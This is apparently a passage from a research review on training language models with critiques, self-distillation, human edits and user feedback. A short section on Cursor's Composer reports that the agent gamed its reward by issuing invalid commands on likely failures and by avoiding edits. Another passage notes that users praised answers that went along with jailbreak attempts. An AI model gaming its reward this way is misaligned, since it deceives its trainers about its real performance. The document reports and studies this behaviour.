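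Some of these losses may come from SDPO's higher learning rate rather than from self-distillation. SDPO's rate was ten times GRPO's, because GRPO was unstable at the higher rate. Larger updates could make a model forget other subjects.

### Whether the update points towards higher reward

The same researchers tested SDPO's updates without waiting for their long-run effects. Let J be the expected reward on new problems and g the direction in which a method changes the model's parameters. A small step of size η changes J by about

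η · ⟨∇J, g⟩,

so the step helps only if g points partly in the same direction as ∇J, the gradient of J. The researchers ran each method on the training problems with the learning rate set to zero, which left the model unchanged, and averaged the gradients. They estimated ∇J by doing the same with GRPO on the new problems. They then computed the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if a small step would lower the reward.

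An ideal teacher would give each answer a probability proportional to π(y) · exp(R(y)/β), where π is the student and R the reward. The log of the student's probability over the teacher's is then a constant minus R(y)/β, so moving towards this teacher is the same as moving towards higher reward, and the reverse-KL failure described in the previous section can't occur.

The actual teachers were far from this ideal. On Qwen3-8B, the cosine similarity was −0.167 for SDPO and +0.121 for GRPO. On Qwen3-14B, it was +0.013 (error 0.112) for SDPO and +0.070 for GRPO. SDPO's gradients were nearly identical across seeds while GRPO's varied widely, but SDPO's signal was less useful.

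However, the test measures only the first small step from the untrained model, and it poorly predicts the result of a whole training run. On Olmo, SDPO had a small positive similarity of +0.062, yet it lost 9.9 points on that model. OPSD, the related method whose teacher reads a worked solution, had a negative similarity in all 24 versions tested on Qwen models, yet some of those versions made large gains on new mathematics problems.

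### Worked solutions or longer reasoning

OPSD's gains have a different explanation. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long passage of reasoning before the answer, and a non-thinking mode, which skips it. The original OPSD pairs a thinking teacher with a non-thinking student, so the teacher has two advantages, the worked solution and the thinking mode. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* varies them separately. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions in non-thinking mode. The untrained model scored 19.3%.

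| What the teacher read | Thinking teacher | Non-thinking teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The problem and its solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| The problem and another problem's solution | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| The problem only | 44.6% | 20.4% |

The gain depended on whether the teacher used thinking mode, and giving the teacher the right solution helped no more than giving it a solution to a different problem. The trained students learned to reason at length even with thinking mode off. Those trained by a thinking teacher wrote answers about three to six times as long as before, and often produced the marker that normally closes a passage of thinking. The untrained model already scored 63.1% with thinking mode on, so OPSD mostly brought out an existing ability.

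Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found the same pattern, which they call reasoning arbitrage. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with thinking teachers and tested them in non-thinking mode on five competitions. After 100 updates, students whose teacher was given only the problem scored higher than students whose teacher was also given the solution. The difference was 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model, 8.6 for the 8-billion one and 1.4 for the smallest, though the last could be due to chance.

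The two audits disagree about the 4-billion-parameter model. The MIT and IBM researchers found that its accuracy fell from 45.8% to 34.4% when they removed the reference solution from the prompt, but was 46.1% when they replaced it with the solution to another problem. When they removed the solution, they kept the instruction to study it and left its space empty, so the wording of the prompt may matter more than the content of the solution.

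*Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) still found gains with both teacher and student in non-thinking mode, so thinking mode can't be the whole explanation. The paper traces these gains to OPSD's cap on how much each candidate token can contribute to the loss. A token's contribution is q · log(q/p), where q is its probability under the teacher and p is its probability under the student.

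Suppose the student gives "wait" and "so" a probability of 0.5 each. The teacher has seen the solution and has less need to reconsider, so it gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The contribution of "so" to the loss is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5), or 0.38, far above the cap. Raising the probability of "so" a little therefore no longer reduces the loss, but raising the probability of "wait" does. He and colleagues show that the update is the same as training towards a different target, here 0.6 for "wait" and 0.4 for "so", so the student moves away from the teacher and reconsiders its work more often.

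He et al. set the cap at 10⁻⁷, while the other OPSD audits used about 0.05. The effect also occurs at the higher cap. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, calculate that a cap of 0.05 removes at least 94% of the positive part of the loss, the part that pulls the student towards tokens the teacher prefers. SDPO's loss has no such cap, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

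To test their account, He and colleagues deliberately trained students to move away from the teacher. The strongest version uses a target proportional to p²/q, which gives "wait" a probability of 0.8 in the example. On AIME 2024, the best results for the three model sizes were 41.0%, 67.1% and 73.8%, up from 14.4%, 23.1% and 27.1%. Answers became roughly four to six times as long. The gains remained when each solution was replaced with one to a different problem. At the strongest setting, students scored 34.2%, 55.8% and 62.9% with the right solutions and 40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5% with irrelevant ones.

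These gains come from the best checkpoints of single training runs, but they are too large for that to explain. They are less impressive than they look because the untrained models already scored 46.7%, 76.4% and 75.6% on the same competition when the MIT and IBM researchers tested them with thinking mode on. Pushing students away from the teacher again mostly restored an ability they already had. With the strongest setting and more training, every answer eventually reached the length limit and accuracy fell to zero.

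*On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers*, a September 2026 paper that shares some authors with SDPO, takes up the question. He et al. cite it for the point that a teacher with privileged information makes more confident predictions and needs less reasoning.

### Four stages between a solution and a better student

A worked solution can improve a student only if four stages succeed, and Qiu and Agarwal tested each one. The teacher must be able to use the solution (source), the teacher's predictions must then favour better reasoning (encoding), the student must learn from those predictions (transmission), and the student must apply what it has learned when the solution is no longer available (expression).

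Reading the solution clearly helped the teacher. On 35 problems that Qwen3-8B had failed 12 times, it succeeded in none of its new attempts when it read only the problem, and in 58.6% when it also read the solution. It also recovered from a partial answer containing a mistake in 88.5% of attempts with the solution, compared with 63.0% without it. But when asked whether a partial answer was correct so far, teachers with the solution identified only 13.0% to 25.5% of the faulty ones, depending on model size. A teacher can apparently use the solution to solve the problem again, and so get past a mistake without noticing it.

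Reading the solution changed the teacher's predictions for every model, but rarely in a way that favoured correct reasoning. If the teacher's disagreement with the student indicated errors, it should be larger for wrong answers than for right ones, but in most settings this was true of only about half of the pairs, as expected by chance. The student then wrote four short continuations from a point just before a mistake. Choosing the continuation the teacher favoured, rather than the one the student favoured, raised the success rate from 57.4% to 63.1% for the smallest model but made no reliable difference for the two larger ones.

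Training repeatedly on problems that the untrained model had failed 12 times raised the share solved at least once in eight tries by 25 to 48 percentage points in non-thinking mode. The trained models were still unreliable in that mode, getting only 3% to 7% of answers right on a stricter set where two judges had confirmed 16 failures in a row. With thinking mode on, they got 62% to 78% right.

The best evidence that solutions can help comes from runs in which teacher and student both used thinking mode. Only the solution distinguished the two, so without it training would change nothing. After 100 updates, standard OPSD left the three Qwen models 1.9 to 3.6 points below their starting accuracy. Purified OPSD, a variant that discounts preferences that come from the solution alone and keeps the target close to the untrained model, left them 0.7 to 1.9 points above it. An Olmo model that started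 at 55.8% accuracy finished at 52.4% with standard OPSD and at 58.5% when only the target was changed in this way. These results show that text given only to the teacher can improve a student. They don't show that the content of the solution matters, which would require repeating the runs with solutions to other problems.

In the last experiment, which used something closer to critiques, GPT-5.6-Sol marked an error in each wrong answer and wrote an instruction for repairing it. The teacher read the instruction and the solution and continued correctly from the error. Qiu and Agarwal then fine-tuned students on these corrections in place of some or all OPSD updates. The students became better at predicting corrections to other problems, but no better at recovering from errors themselves than students trained with standard OPSD. Training only on corrections lowered accuracy on the five competitions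 by 7.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.4 for the 8-billion one. The recovery test had only 25 and 20 problems, and the untrained models already solved about nine in ten of them, which left little room for improvement.

### The imitation gap

Even a teacher that used its information perfectly could ask too much of the student. The student must choose its next token from the prompt and the text so far, which together form its observation z. The teacher also reads privileged information R, such as a critique. Hossain and colleagues prove that if training minimizes the average forward KL from teacher to student, the best possible student is

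p*(· | z) = E[ q(· | z, R) ],

where q is the teacher's prediction and the average is over everything R could be, given z. The loss that remains is I(A; R | z), the information that the teacher's next token A carries about R beyond what z already reveals. No amount of training removes it. The averaged prediction is also at least as uncertain as the teacher's predictions are on average.

The part of the forward KL that depends on the student is −Σ q(a) · log p(a). Averaging over R replaces q with its mean, and a prediction p minimizes the averaged expression exactly when p equals that mean.

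Suppose users ask a model to write the date 3/4 in words. Half are British, and their critique reads "It's 3 April". The other half are American, and theirs reads "It's March 4". The teacher sees the critique and gives the right version a probability of 0.95. The student can't tell the users apart, so it minimizes its loss by giving each version 0.5. Its loss never falls below 0.49, and it is right half the time, compared with 95% for the teacher. SDPO uses reverse KL, which produces a geometric average instead of an ordinary one, but the student's probabilities are still 0.5 in this symmetrical case.

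The gap doesn't arise in the same way when the prompt determines the feedback. If every training problem comes with one fixed solution, z determines R and the remaining loss is zero. A large enough student could then match the teacher perfectly by memorizing the solutions, but this would help only on the training problems. Feedback on a particular attempt can't be fully predicted while the student is writing the opening, because two attempts with the same opening can fail for different reasons.

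Hossain and colleagues estimated how much the teacher relies on information the student lacks. They cut off failed attempts at various points and had the model continue after reading different things. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer.

| What the model read | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 37% | 50% |
| The worked solution | 77% | 67% |
| The final answer only | 61% | 59% |
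| An unrelated solution | 32% | 37% |

The solution made little difference on attempts that had ended correctly, raising success from 95% to 99% for the smaller model. The teacher's advantage is therefore mostly on failed attempts, and much of it comes from knowing the final answer, which a student can't imitate on a new problem. For the larger model, a solution with every trace of the final answer removed raised success by only one percentage point. About 70% of the attempts OPSD trained on never reached a right answer.

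The OASIS method trains only on attempts that reached the right answer, and its teacher reads another of the model's own attempts instead of a solution. It improved accuracy by 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three model sizes, while OPSD's gain fell from 3.05 points for the smallest model to 0.14 for the largest. OASIS also generates 512 attempts per update, compared with OPSD's 32. The teacher has almost no advantage on successful attempts, so OASIS can hardly be passing on knowledge from the text the teacher reads.

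Liu, Delafrooz Noroozi and Madhow (2026), in *MASS*, keep the solution but make the teacher less dependent on any one part of it. They hide different passages in several copies of the solution and train the student on the teacher's average prediction across the copies. MASS scored 4.3 to 5.2 points higher than OPSD on three Qwen models and one Olmo model. In a longer run, OPSD peaked early and then declined, while MASS kept improving.

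Comparisons with OPSD depend heavily on who runs it. On the same three competitions, Hossain and colleagues measured a gain from OPSD of 0.14 points for Qwen3-8B, the MIT and IBM researchers measured 1.9, and Liu and colleagues measured 3.0. These differences are about as large as the effects the audits try to explain.

### Whether corrections fall where the errors are

In nearly all these experiments the teacher read a worked solution, and the students had at most 14 billion parameters. A worked solution shows how to solve a problem but not where a particular attempt went wrong, so the results are only indirect evidence about critiques. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested critiques directly, on models with up to 32 billion parameters:

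1. They collected wrong answers to logic puzzles and mathematics problems. One model marked the faulty sentences, and two judge models had to confirm each one.
2. The teacher re-scored each answer after reading either the correct solution or a critique that quoted faulty sentences and explained what was wrong with them.
3. They measured how much the text changed the teacher's predictions, and how much it changed the probability of the tokens the student had written. From both they subtracted the effect of a solution or critique that belonged to another problem.
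4. They compared the 20 tokens after the first faulty sentence with similar stretches after sound sentences.

The score for each answer is

Z = (s_error − mean(s_sound)) / std(s_sound),

where s is the average signal in a stretch. They adjusted it so that a teacher that reacts no more to errors than to anything else scores zero. A useful teacher should have a positive score for the change in its predictions and a negative one for the probability of the student's tokens. The table gives the two scores, in that order, for the hardest mathematics problems.

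| What the teacher read | Qwen3-1.7B | Olmo-3-7B | Olmo-3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | +0.07, +0.17 | −0.01, −0.03 | +0.15, −0.06 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.78, −0.54 | +0.88, −0.49 | +1.20, −0.62 |
| Critique by the student itself | +0.18, −0.07 | +0.33, −0.14 | +0.40, −0.42 |

A teacher model given the solution barely responded to the student's errors, while one given GPT-5.2's critique responded strongly and assigned a lower probability to the student's next words. The critics were given the same solution as the teacher, so any extra information about the problem could only have come from GPT-5.2 itself. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error requires searching for it by comparing the attempt with the solution. A model can do this while writing a critique, but re-scoring an answer doesn't prompt it to.

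Small models are poor at finding the errors in wrong answers. GPT-5.2 quoted a passage within five sentences of a real error in 57% to 67% of wrong answers, while Qwen3-1.7B did so in about 20%. On one logic puzzle, Qwen3-1.7B listed five errors and described each one as correct.

The quotation in a critique mainly determined where the teacher's scores changed, and the explanation determined whether the teacher marked down the student's reasoning. On the logic puzzles, the student's tokens scored −0.62 with both parts, −0.47 with the explanation alone and −0.16 with the quotation alone. Quoting also helps because the teacher doesn't have access to the whole attempt while re-scoring it.

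The corrections come just after the error, because the test measures the words that follow the faulty sentence. There, the teacher often favored words such as "wait" and "but". On the logic puzzles, such words became its top prediction for 23.9% of the tokens examined after errors and 7.7% of those elsewhere. A student trained this way may learn to notice mistakes it has just made more than to avoid them.

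Better-placed corrections did not clearly improve training. Maniparambil and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 logic puzzles and tested it on larger ones. GRPO alone reached 50.9%. Adding a teacher that had read critiques by GPT-5 mini raised this by 5.5 points, while adding one that had read the solutions raised it by 5.8. Using both brought accuracy to 60.6%, or 59.3% when the student wrote the critiques itself, so critiques added something that solutions did not. In a separate single-run pilot on four puzzles that Olmo-3-7B-Think had failed 64 times, training with critiques solved two that GRPO never solved. Every critic in these experiments had read the correct solution, which critics of new work usually don't have.

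## Studies of people who rate, edit and criticise

Most of the critics in the training experiments were language models. Human critics are more expensive, and whether their critiques and corrections are worth collecting depends partly on how long these take to write and how much people agree with each other.

### Ratings, markings and corrections of translations

Between 2018 and 2020, Julia Kreutzer, Stefan Riezler and co-authors made some of the most direct comparisons of feedback types, using machine translation. Their translation systems were far weaker than current models, so the training results are now only of historical interest, but the findings about annotators are probably still more relevant.

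Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, compared ratings with preferences. Sixteen students rated 800 translations of sentences from TED talks on a five-point scale, and 14 students chose the better translation in each of 400 pairs made from the same material. The students found comparing slightly easier than rating, as researchers often assume, but agreement was similarly low for both tasks. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for preferences. Adjusting for some students being more generous than others raised the figure for ratings to 0.28, and keeping only the eight most self-consistent students raised it to 0.51.

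Ratings of these 800 translations were enough to train a reward model that improved the translation system by more than one point of BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation. An earlier system had failed to learn from 148,000 star ratings that online shoppers gave to translated product titles. The same training methods had worked with simulated ratings, so Kreutzer and colleagues blame the failure on unreliable user ratings.

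*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) compared corrections with error markings, a simple kind of critique. Ten annotators, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, worked on German translations of English TED talks. Each corrected 100 sentences, marked the wrong words in another 100, and chose between the two methods for a further 100. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. Annotators agreed more on how much of a sentence was wrong when they corrected it (0.54) than when they marked it (0.20).

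The researchers then fine-tuned the translation system on about 1,000 sentences of each kind. The table's last column shows how many edits per 100 words are needed to turn the system's translations into the reference translations.

| Feedback used in training | BLEU (higher is better) | Edits needed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 | 58.6 |
| Corrections | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| A fifth of the corrections | 24.1 | 57.9 |
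| Error markings | 24.6 | 57.4 |
| Random markings | 24.1 | 58.1 |
| Corrections reduced to the share of words changed | 24.6 | 57.4 |

Making a fifth of the corrections took about as long as making all the markings, so markings gave better results on both measures for the same annotation time. On a third measure, METEOR, the full set of corrections did slightly better than the markings. Three bilingual judges found that 65% of translations were at least as good as before when the model was trained on corrections, and 64% when it was trained on markings.

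The last two rows cast doubt on the idea that corrections teach more than ratings. Random markings produced about two fifths of the reduction in edits, perhaps because any training on similar talks helps. Training on a single number in place of each correction worked as well as training on the corrected text. The study found no advantage for corrections, but all these differences are small, so it can't rule out a modest one.

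### Critiques and edits on a larger scale

The chip maker NVIDIA collected a much larger set of critiques and edits of chatbot answers, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues describe in *HelpSteer3* (2025). More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries took part. For each answer, three to five annotators each wrote a critique of 50 to 250 words, starting with how helpful the answer was overall. Other annotators then edited some of the answers to follow the critiques. Annotators for science and coding needed a relevant degree or work experience. They could look up facts online but not use language models.

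After filtering, the collection has critiques of about 82,000 answers but edits of only about 14,000. Annotators didn't edit answers that most critics had found perfectly helpful, because there was nothing to improve, or not helpful at all, because they would have needed complete rewriting. A model trained on the edits therefore learns from few examples of how to repair the worst answers.

Wang and colleagues found that when one critic disagreed with the rest, that critic was usually mistaken. They kept only the three critiques whose verdicts agreed most closely, and dropped answers on which even those three differed widely. This works well when most annotators can see what is wrong, but it can discard correct critiques when a flaw is hard to spot. Suppose each of five annotators has a 20% chance of noticing a subtle error, and only those who notice it give a low verdict. At least one will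 notice it 67% of the time, but three or more will do so only 6% of the time. When only one or two notice, the filter discards their critiques and keeps three that missed the error.

### The skill each kind of feedback demands

Rating an answer requires recognizing whether it is good, criticizing it requires finding what is wrong, and correcting it requires writing something better. These differences matter most when the model is more capable than the person overseeing it.

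Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a less able reviewer objects to 16 of its answers, of which eight are wrong and eight are right. If she only rates the answers, her objections are useful, because half the answers she rejects are wrong, compared with one in seven of those she accepts. If she instead rewrites the 16 answers, repairing two of the wrong ones and spoiling all eight right ones, only 74 of the 100 answers are correct, and a model that imitates them gets worse. Training the model to prefer her edits to its drafts doesn't help either, since the edit is worse than the draft in eight pairs and better in only two.

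A reviewer who writes critiques can leave the model to fix the answer. She also doesn't have to understand all of it, because pointing out one faulty step in a long proof may take less skill than judging whether the whole proof is correct. But the model may accept her mistaken objections along with her sound ones.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, provide some evidence that a model can benefit from critiques that don't say how to fix the mistakes. They took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems in which people had judged each step. A simulated user wrote comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". The model revised the solutions, and the researchers trained it to prefer the revisions to the originals. Its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Part of the gain may come from extra practice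 rather than the comments.

Few studies directly measure the gaps between these skills in people. The closest figures in *HelpSteer3* are for language models that learned from people's critiques and edits. The table shows how a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, when different models criticized and edited its answers. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

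| Who criticized the answer | Who edited it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | 85.0 |
| The same model | The same model | 84.6 |
| A model trained on people's critiques | The same model | 85.4 |
| A model trained on people's critiques | A model trained on people's edits | 87.0 |
| Nobody | A model trained on people's edits | 84.5 |

Neither the trained critic nor the trained editor helped much on its own, although some of the differences are within the margin of error. On AlpacaEval, which has easier requests, the editor scored higher without critiques (67.4) than a similarly trained editor that read them (64.4). Critiques seem to be worth the effort mainly when it isn't obvious what needs fixing.

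Getting past a mistake can also be easier than identifying it. In Qiu and Agarwal's experiments, models that had read a solution often got past a mistake in a partial answer without being able to identify it. People may do the same when they rewrite a paragraph that seems wrong without knowing why.

Simulations can compare kinds of feedback without these human limits. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) generated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and two kinds of description for ten control tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk. They trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and an agent on that model's rewards. Descriptions generally worked best and were the most robust when the researchers added errors. Each description gave the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions, so it covered many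 choices, as a critique can.

In these simulations, a correction takes no more effort than a rating, and all corrections come from an expert agent that performs better than the learner. The results therefore show which feedback would be most useful if people could supply each kind equally well. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people, and they encourage studies of human annotators to measure how much error each kind of feedback contains.

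### What editors miss and what they add

People who edit a draft tend to keep its mistakes if the text reads well. In the 2020 translation study, one speaker mentioned a program called "cadnano", which the system rendered as "Caboano". The annotators could see the English sentence but left the wrong name in place. The researchers call this the "telephone game" effect, after the game in which a whispered message changes as people pass it on. They found that errors of meaning survived when more obvious problems elsewhere in the sentence needed fixing. The corrected sentences also kept much of the system's structure and word choice. The theory of partial edits predicts this bias for users who consider only small changes to a draft.

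Annotators also changed things that were not wrong. They left 26% of sentences untouched when marking errors but only 0.3% when correcting, and they changed more than twice as many words as they marked, although the translations were of similar quality. One annotator corrected a "thick" forest to a "dense" one, as the German required, but also replaced "it was" with a wordier phrase that meant the same.

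Editors' own opinions caused problems in *HelpSteer3* too. Early in the project, many editors ignored the critiques and made the changes they thought were needed. These edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the critiques lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors preferred deleting because it takes less work than writing. The researchers used pairs of good and bad edits to train a reward model that could tell the two apart.

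Instructions to annotators can also introduce bias. NVIDIA encouraged annotators who critiqued code to say whether it had enough comments, and editors then made the coding answers about a third longer. Some of the added text handled cases that the original code had missed, but some probably reflects the guideline more than what users wanted.

Misra and colleagues argue that people who edit text for their own use can be expected to make edits of reasonable quality because they need the result, whereas an annotator does an artificial task for pay. But a user who needs only one paragraph may ignore the rest, and the clinicians in Jeong and colleagues' study added facts that were not available to the model.

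### Complaints and silence in chat logs

In 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* considered it unrealistic to expect anything except bandit feedback from people using a chatbot. Chat logs have since shown that users often say what they want changed. WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, is the most common source. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort its user messages:

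- 40.4% were new requests and 27.1% were opening requests.
- 26.5% tried again with some feedback or clarification.
- 4.8% repeated the request without adding anything.
- 1.3% expressed praise or satisfaction.

After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were renewed attempts that included feedback. But the average conversation had only 2.5 turns, so these late complaints come from a small group of persistent users. Users who are satisfied or give up usually leave without commenting.

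These counts depend on how well a model can recognize feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand. Two annotators agreed fairly well on whether a message contained feedback (Cohen's κ of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). GPT-4o-mini did much worse, finding only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

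Users rarely praised models, and they sometimes praised the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise a model when it went along with an inappropriate request. In logs from a site where people compare chatbots, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around a model's safety rules. A developer who trained on all praise would reinforce some of the answers that went along with such requests.

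Much dissatisfaction never appears in the logs. For *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 paid participants talked to one of 20 models and privately noted why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. One participant, who was preparing for a conference abroad, received a standard travel checklist. The participant privately noted that it was generic and ignored the conference, but the next message only asked for a structured breakdown. Current models had difficulty inferring such thoughts from the conversation. Showing a model the participants' notes improved its predictions of their behaviour by 42%.

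Participants in *ThoughtTrace* tried again or asked for a revision in only 2.9% of their messages, compared with 26.5% in WildChat. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the WildChat category also includes clarifications and the *ThoughtTrace* participants had only ten minutes for each task. Many of them also used much newer models, which may have given them less to complain about. If better models receive fewer complaints, this source of feedback will shrink as models improve, and the remaining errors may be ones that users don't notice.

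### Training on users' messages

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints improves training. They collected prompts whose answers had drawn a complaint and had GPT-4o-mini write new answers, either from the prompt alone or with the original answer and the complaint as well. They then fine-tuned two small models on 20,000 of the new answers. The table shows results with WildChat data on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, and WildBench, a set of longer and more detailed requests. GPT-4 judged the answers, and higher scores are better.

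| Fine-tuning data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written after reading the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the detailed requests. Most of Mistral's gains came from imitating a stronger model, regardless of the prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. The imitation gap may also contribute, since GPT-4o-mini had information from the complaint that the trained model has to infer.

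Re-scoring the original answers gave smaller but more consistent gains. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* used 14,000 WildChat conversations, selected for signs of dissatisfaction or requests for changes. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, creative writing and difficult technical requests rose by 0.8 to 2.5 points. With the same number of randomly chosen conversations, the win rate rose only to 50.7%, and the score on technical requests fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval from the selected conversations but lost 1.2 on technical requests.

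The conversations were with older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so Qwen was trained on complaints about answers it hadn't written. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers cut its AlpacaEval win rate from 37.9% to 18.9%. This rules out imitation as the source of the gains, but not a general effect of self-distillation, such as the gains other researchers found when the teacher was given irrelevant solutions.

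When a user changed the subject, the method left most of the previous answer's token probabilities almost unchanged, so irrelevant messages did little harm. Relevant but harmful messages are a bigger problem. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* warns that the method can't by itself distinguish ordinary feedback from attempts to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour.

It can be unclear how widely even a sincere complaint applies. A user who asks for a more formal email may want all emails to be more formal, only work emails, or only emails to that recipient. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one message may imply several changes that apply under different conditions, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change. Users also differ in how long they want answers to be. When Jin, Xu and co-authors inferred the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from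 their conversations, 50% seemed to prefer long, informative answers and 36% short ones. A model trained on everyone's complaints about length would be trained towards contradictory behaviour unless it also learned which user was asking.

### Accepted and rejected code

Companies that make coding assistants can see what users do with an answer as well as what they write. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next change. Cursor says that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company trains it by reinforcement learning on records of which suggestions users accept or reject.

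Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a similar system for Composer, the company's coding agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They convert users' responses into rewards and can release an updated model as often as every five hours. In a comparison test on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Each update needs a large batch of interactions because the signal is so noisy.

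Composer also learned to exploit the way the company calculated rewards. The company originally discarded interactions in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Later, it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

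Cursor's results show that a company can improve a product with feedback from ordinary use, but they provide little evidence about the value of critiques, because the system reduces each complaint to a reward before the training algorithm uses it. Whether an edit stays in the code is also an imperfect sign of its quality, since a programmer may keep a faulty edit because nobody has found the fault.

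## Tests with wrong, incomplete or ambiguous critiques

People miss real faults in a model's work, and critics also report faults that aren't there. Several experiments vary the quality of the critiques, or challenge a model's answers whether or not they are right, to see how it responds. Most measure only how the model revises its answers and don't train it on the result, but they still matter for training because several methods train on revisions of this kind.

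### Critics that invent faults

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs, described each bug, and rated critiques without knowing who had written them. CriticGPT caught far more of the bugs than human reviewers did, but it also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often. When people could delete or change its comments, the finished critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and made fewer false claims.

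A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs and is also wrong more often. McAleese and colleagues could shift this balance by generating many candidate critiques and giving more or less weight to the number of comments when choosing among them. They didn't know which balance is best for training, because finding out would require collecting data and training a model for each one.

Later measurements of false alarms range from none to nearly half. In *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 70B flagged 47% of correct database queries as defective, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 33%, and o3-mini flagged none. These are older models, and the test had only 15 correct queries. In *RPCBench* (2026), 11 models objected to 0.55% of sound requests for recommendations, but they caught the false premise in only 49% of matching flawed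 requests. The models hadn't been asked to look for faults, which may explain why they objected so rarely. *MMPCBench* (2026), a similar test with images, found that models that catch more errors can also raise more false alarms.

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) gave three reviewers the same 100 answers to olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the answers and revised each rejected answer once after reading the reviewer's critique. None of the reviewers saw the correct answers.

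| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Right answers after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| The same model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 52 |

Gemini found the most errors in its own answers but also rejected a third of the right ones. The rate for gpt-oss-20b is low partly because 16% of its reviews were unreadable and Tanveer counted them as approvals. The difference between 58 and 64 right answers could be due to chance.

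Counting every critique of a right answer as false can overstate how many critiques are wrong, because faulty reasoning sometimes leads to a right answer. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a model critic rejected the reasoning in 181 of 195 solutions with right answers. People checked eight of these rejections and agreed with all of them. Similarly, a criticism that matches nothing on a reference list of known flaws may still be valid. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) examined 100 such unmatched criticisms, written by models about research papers. Its developers judged 13 to be incorrect and 67 to be valid or plausible.

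### Giving up right answers

False critiques did little damage in Tanveer's experiment because Gemini rarely changed its answers in response. It kept 15 of the 18 correct answers that were falsely rejected and changed the other three to wrong ones. If it had changed all 18 to wrong answers, only 43 answers would have been right at the end, fewer than with no reviewer. Training a model to act on critiques more readily would remove this protection unless the model also learned to recognize bad critiques.

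In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) tested challenges that contained no specific criticism. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions and then read "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" whether their answers were right or wrong. When Qwen3-4B had at most 96 tokens to reply, it gave up 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it gave up 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, which raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. A challenge without specific criticism can therefore be useful if it makes the model check its work.

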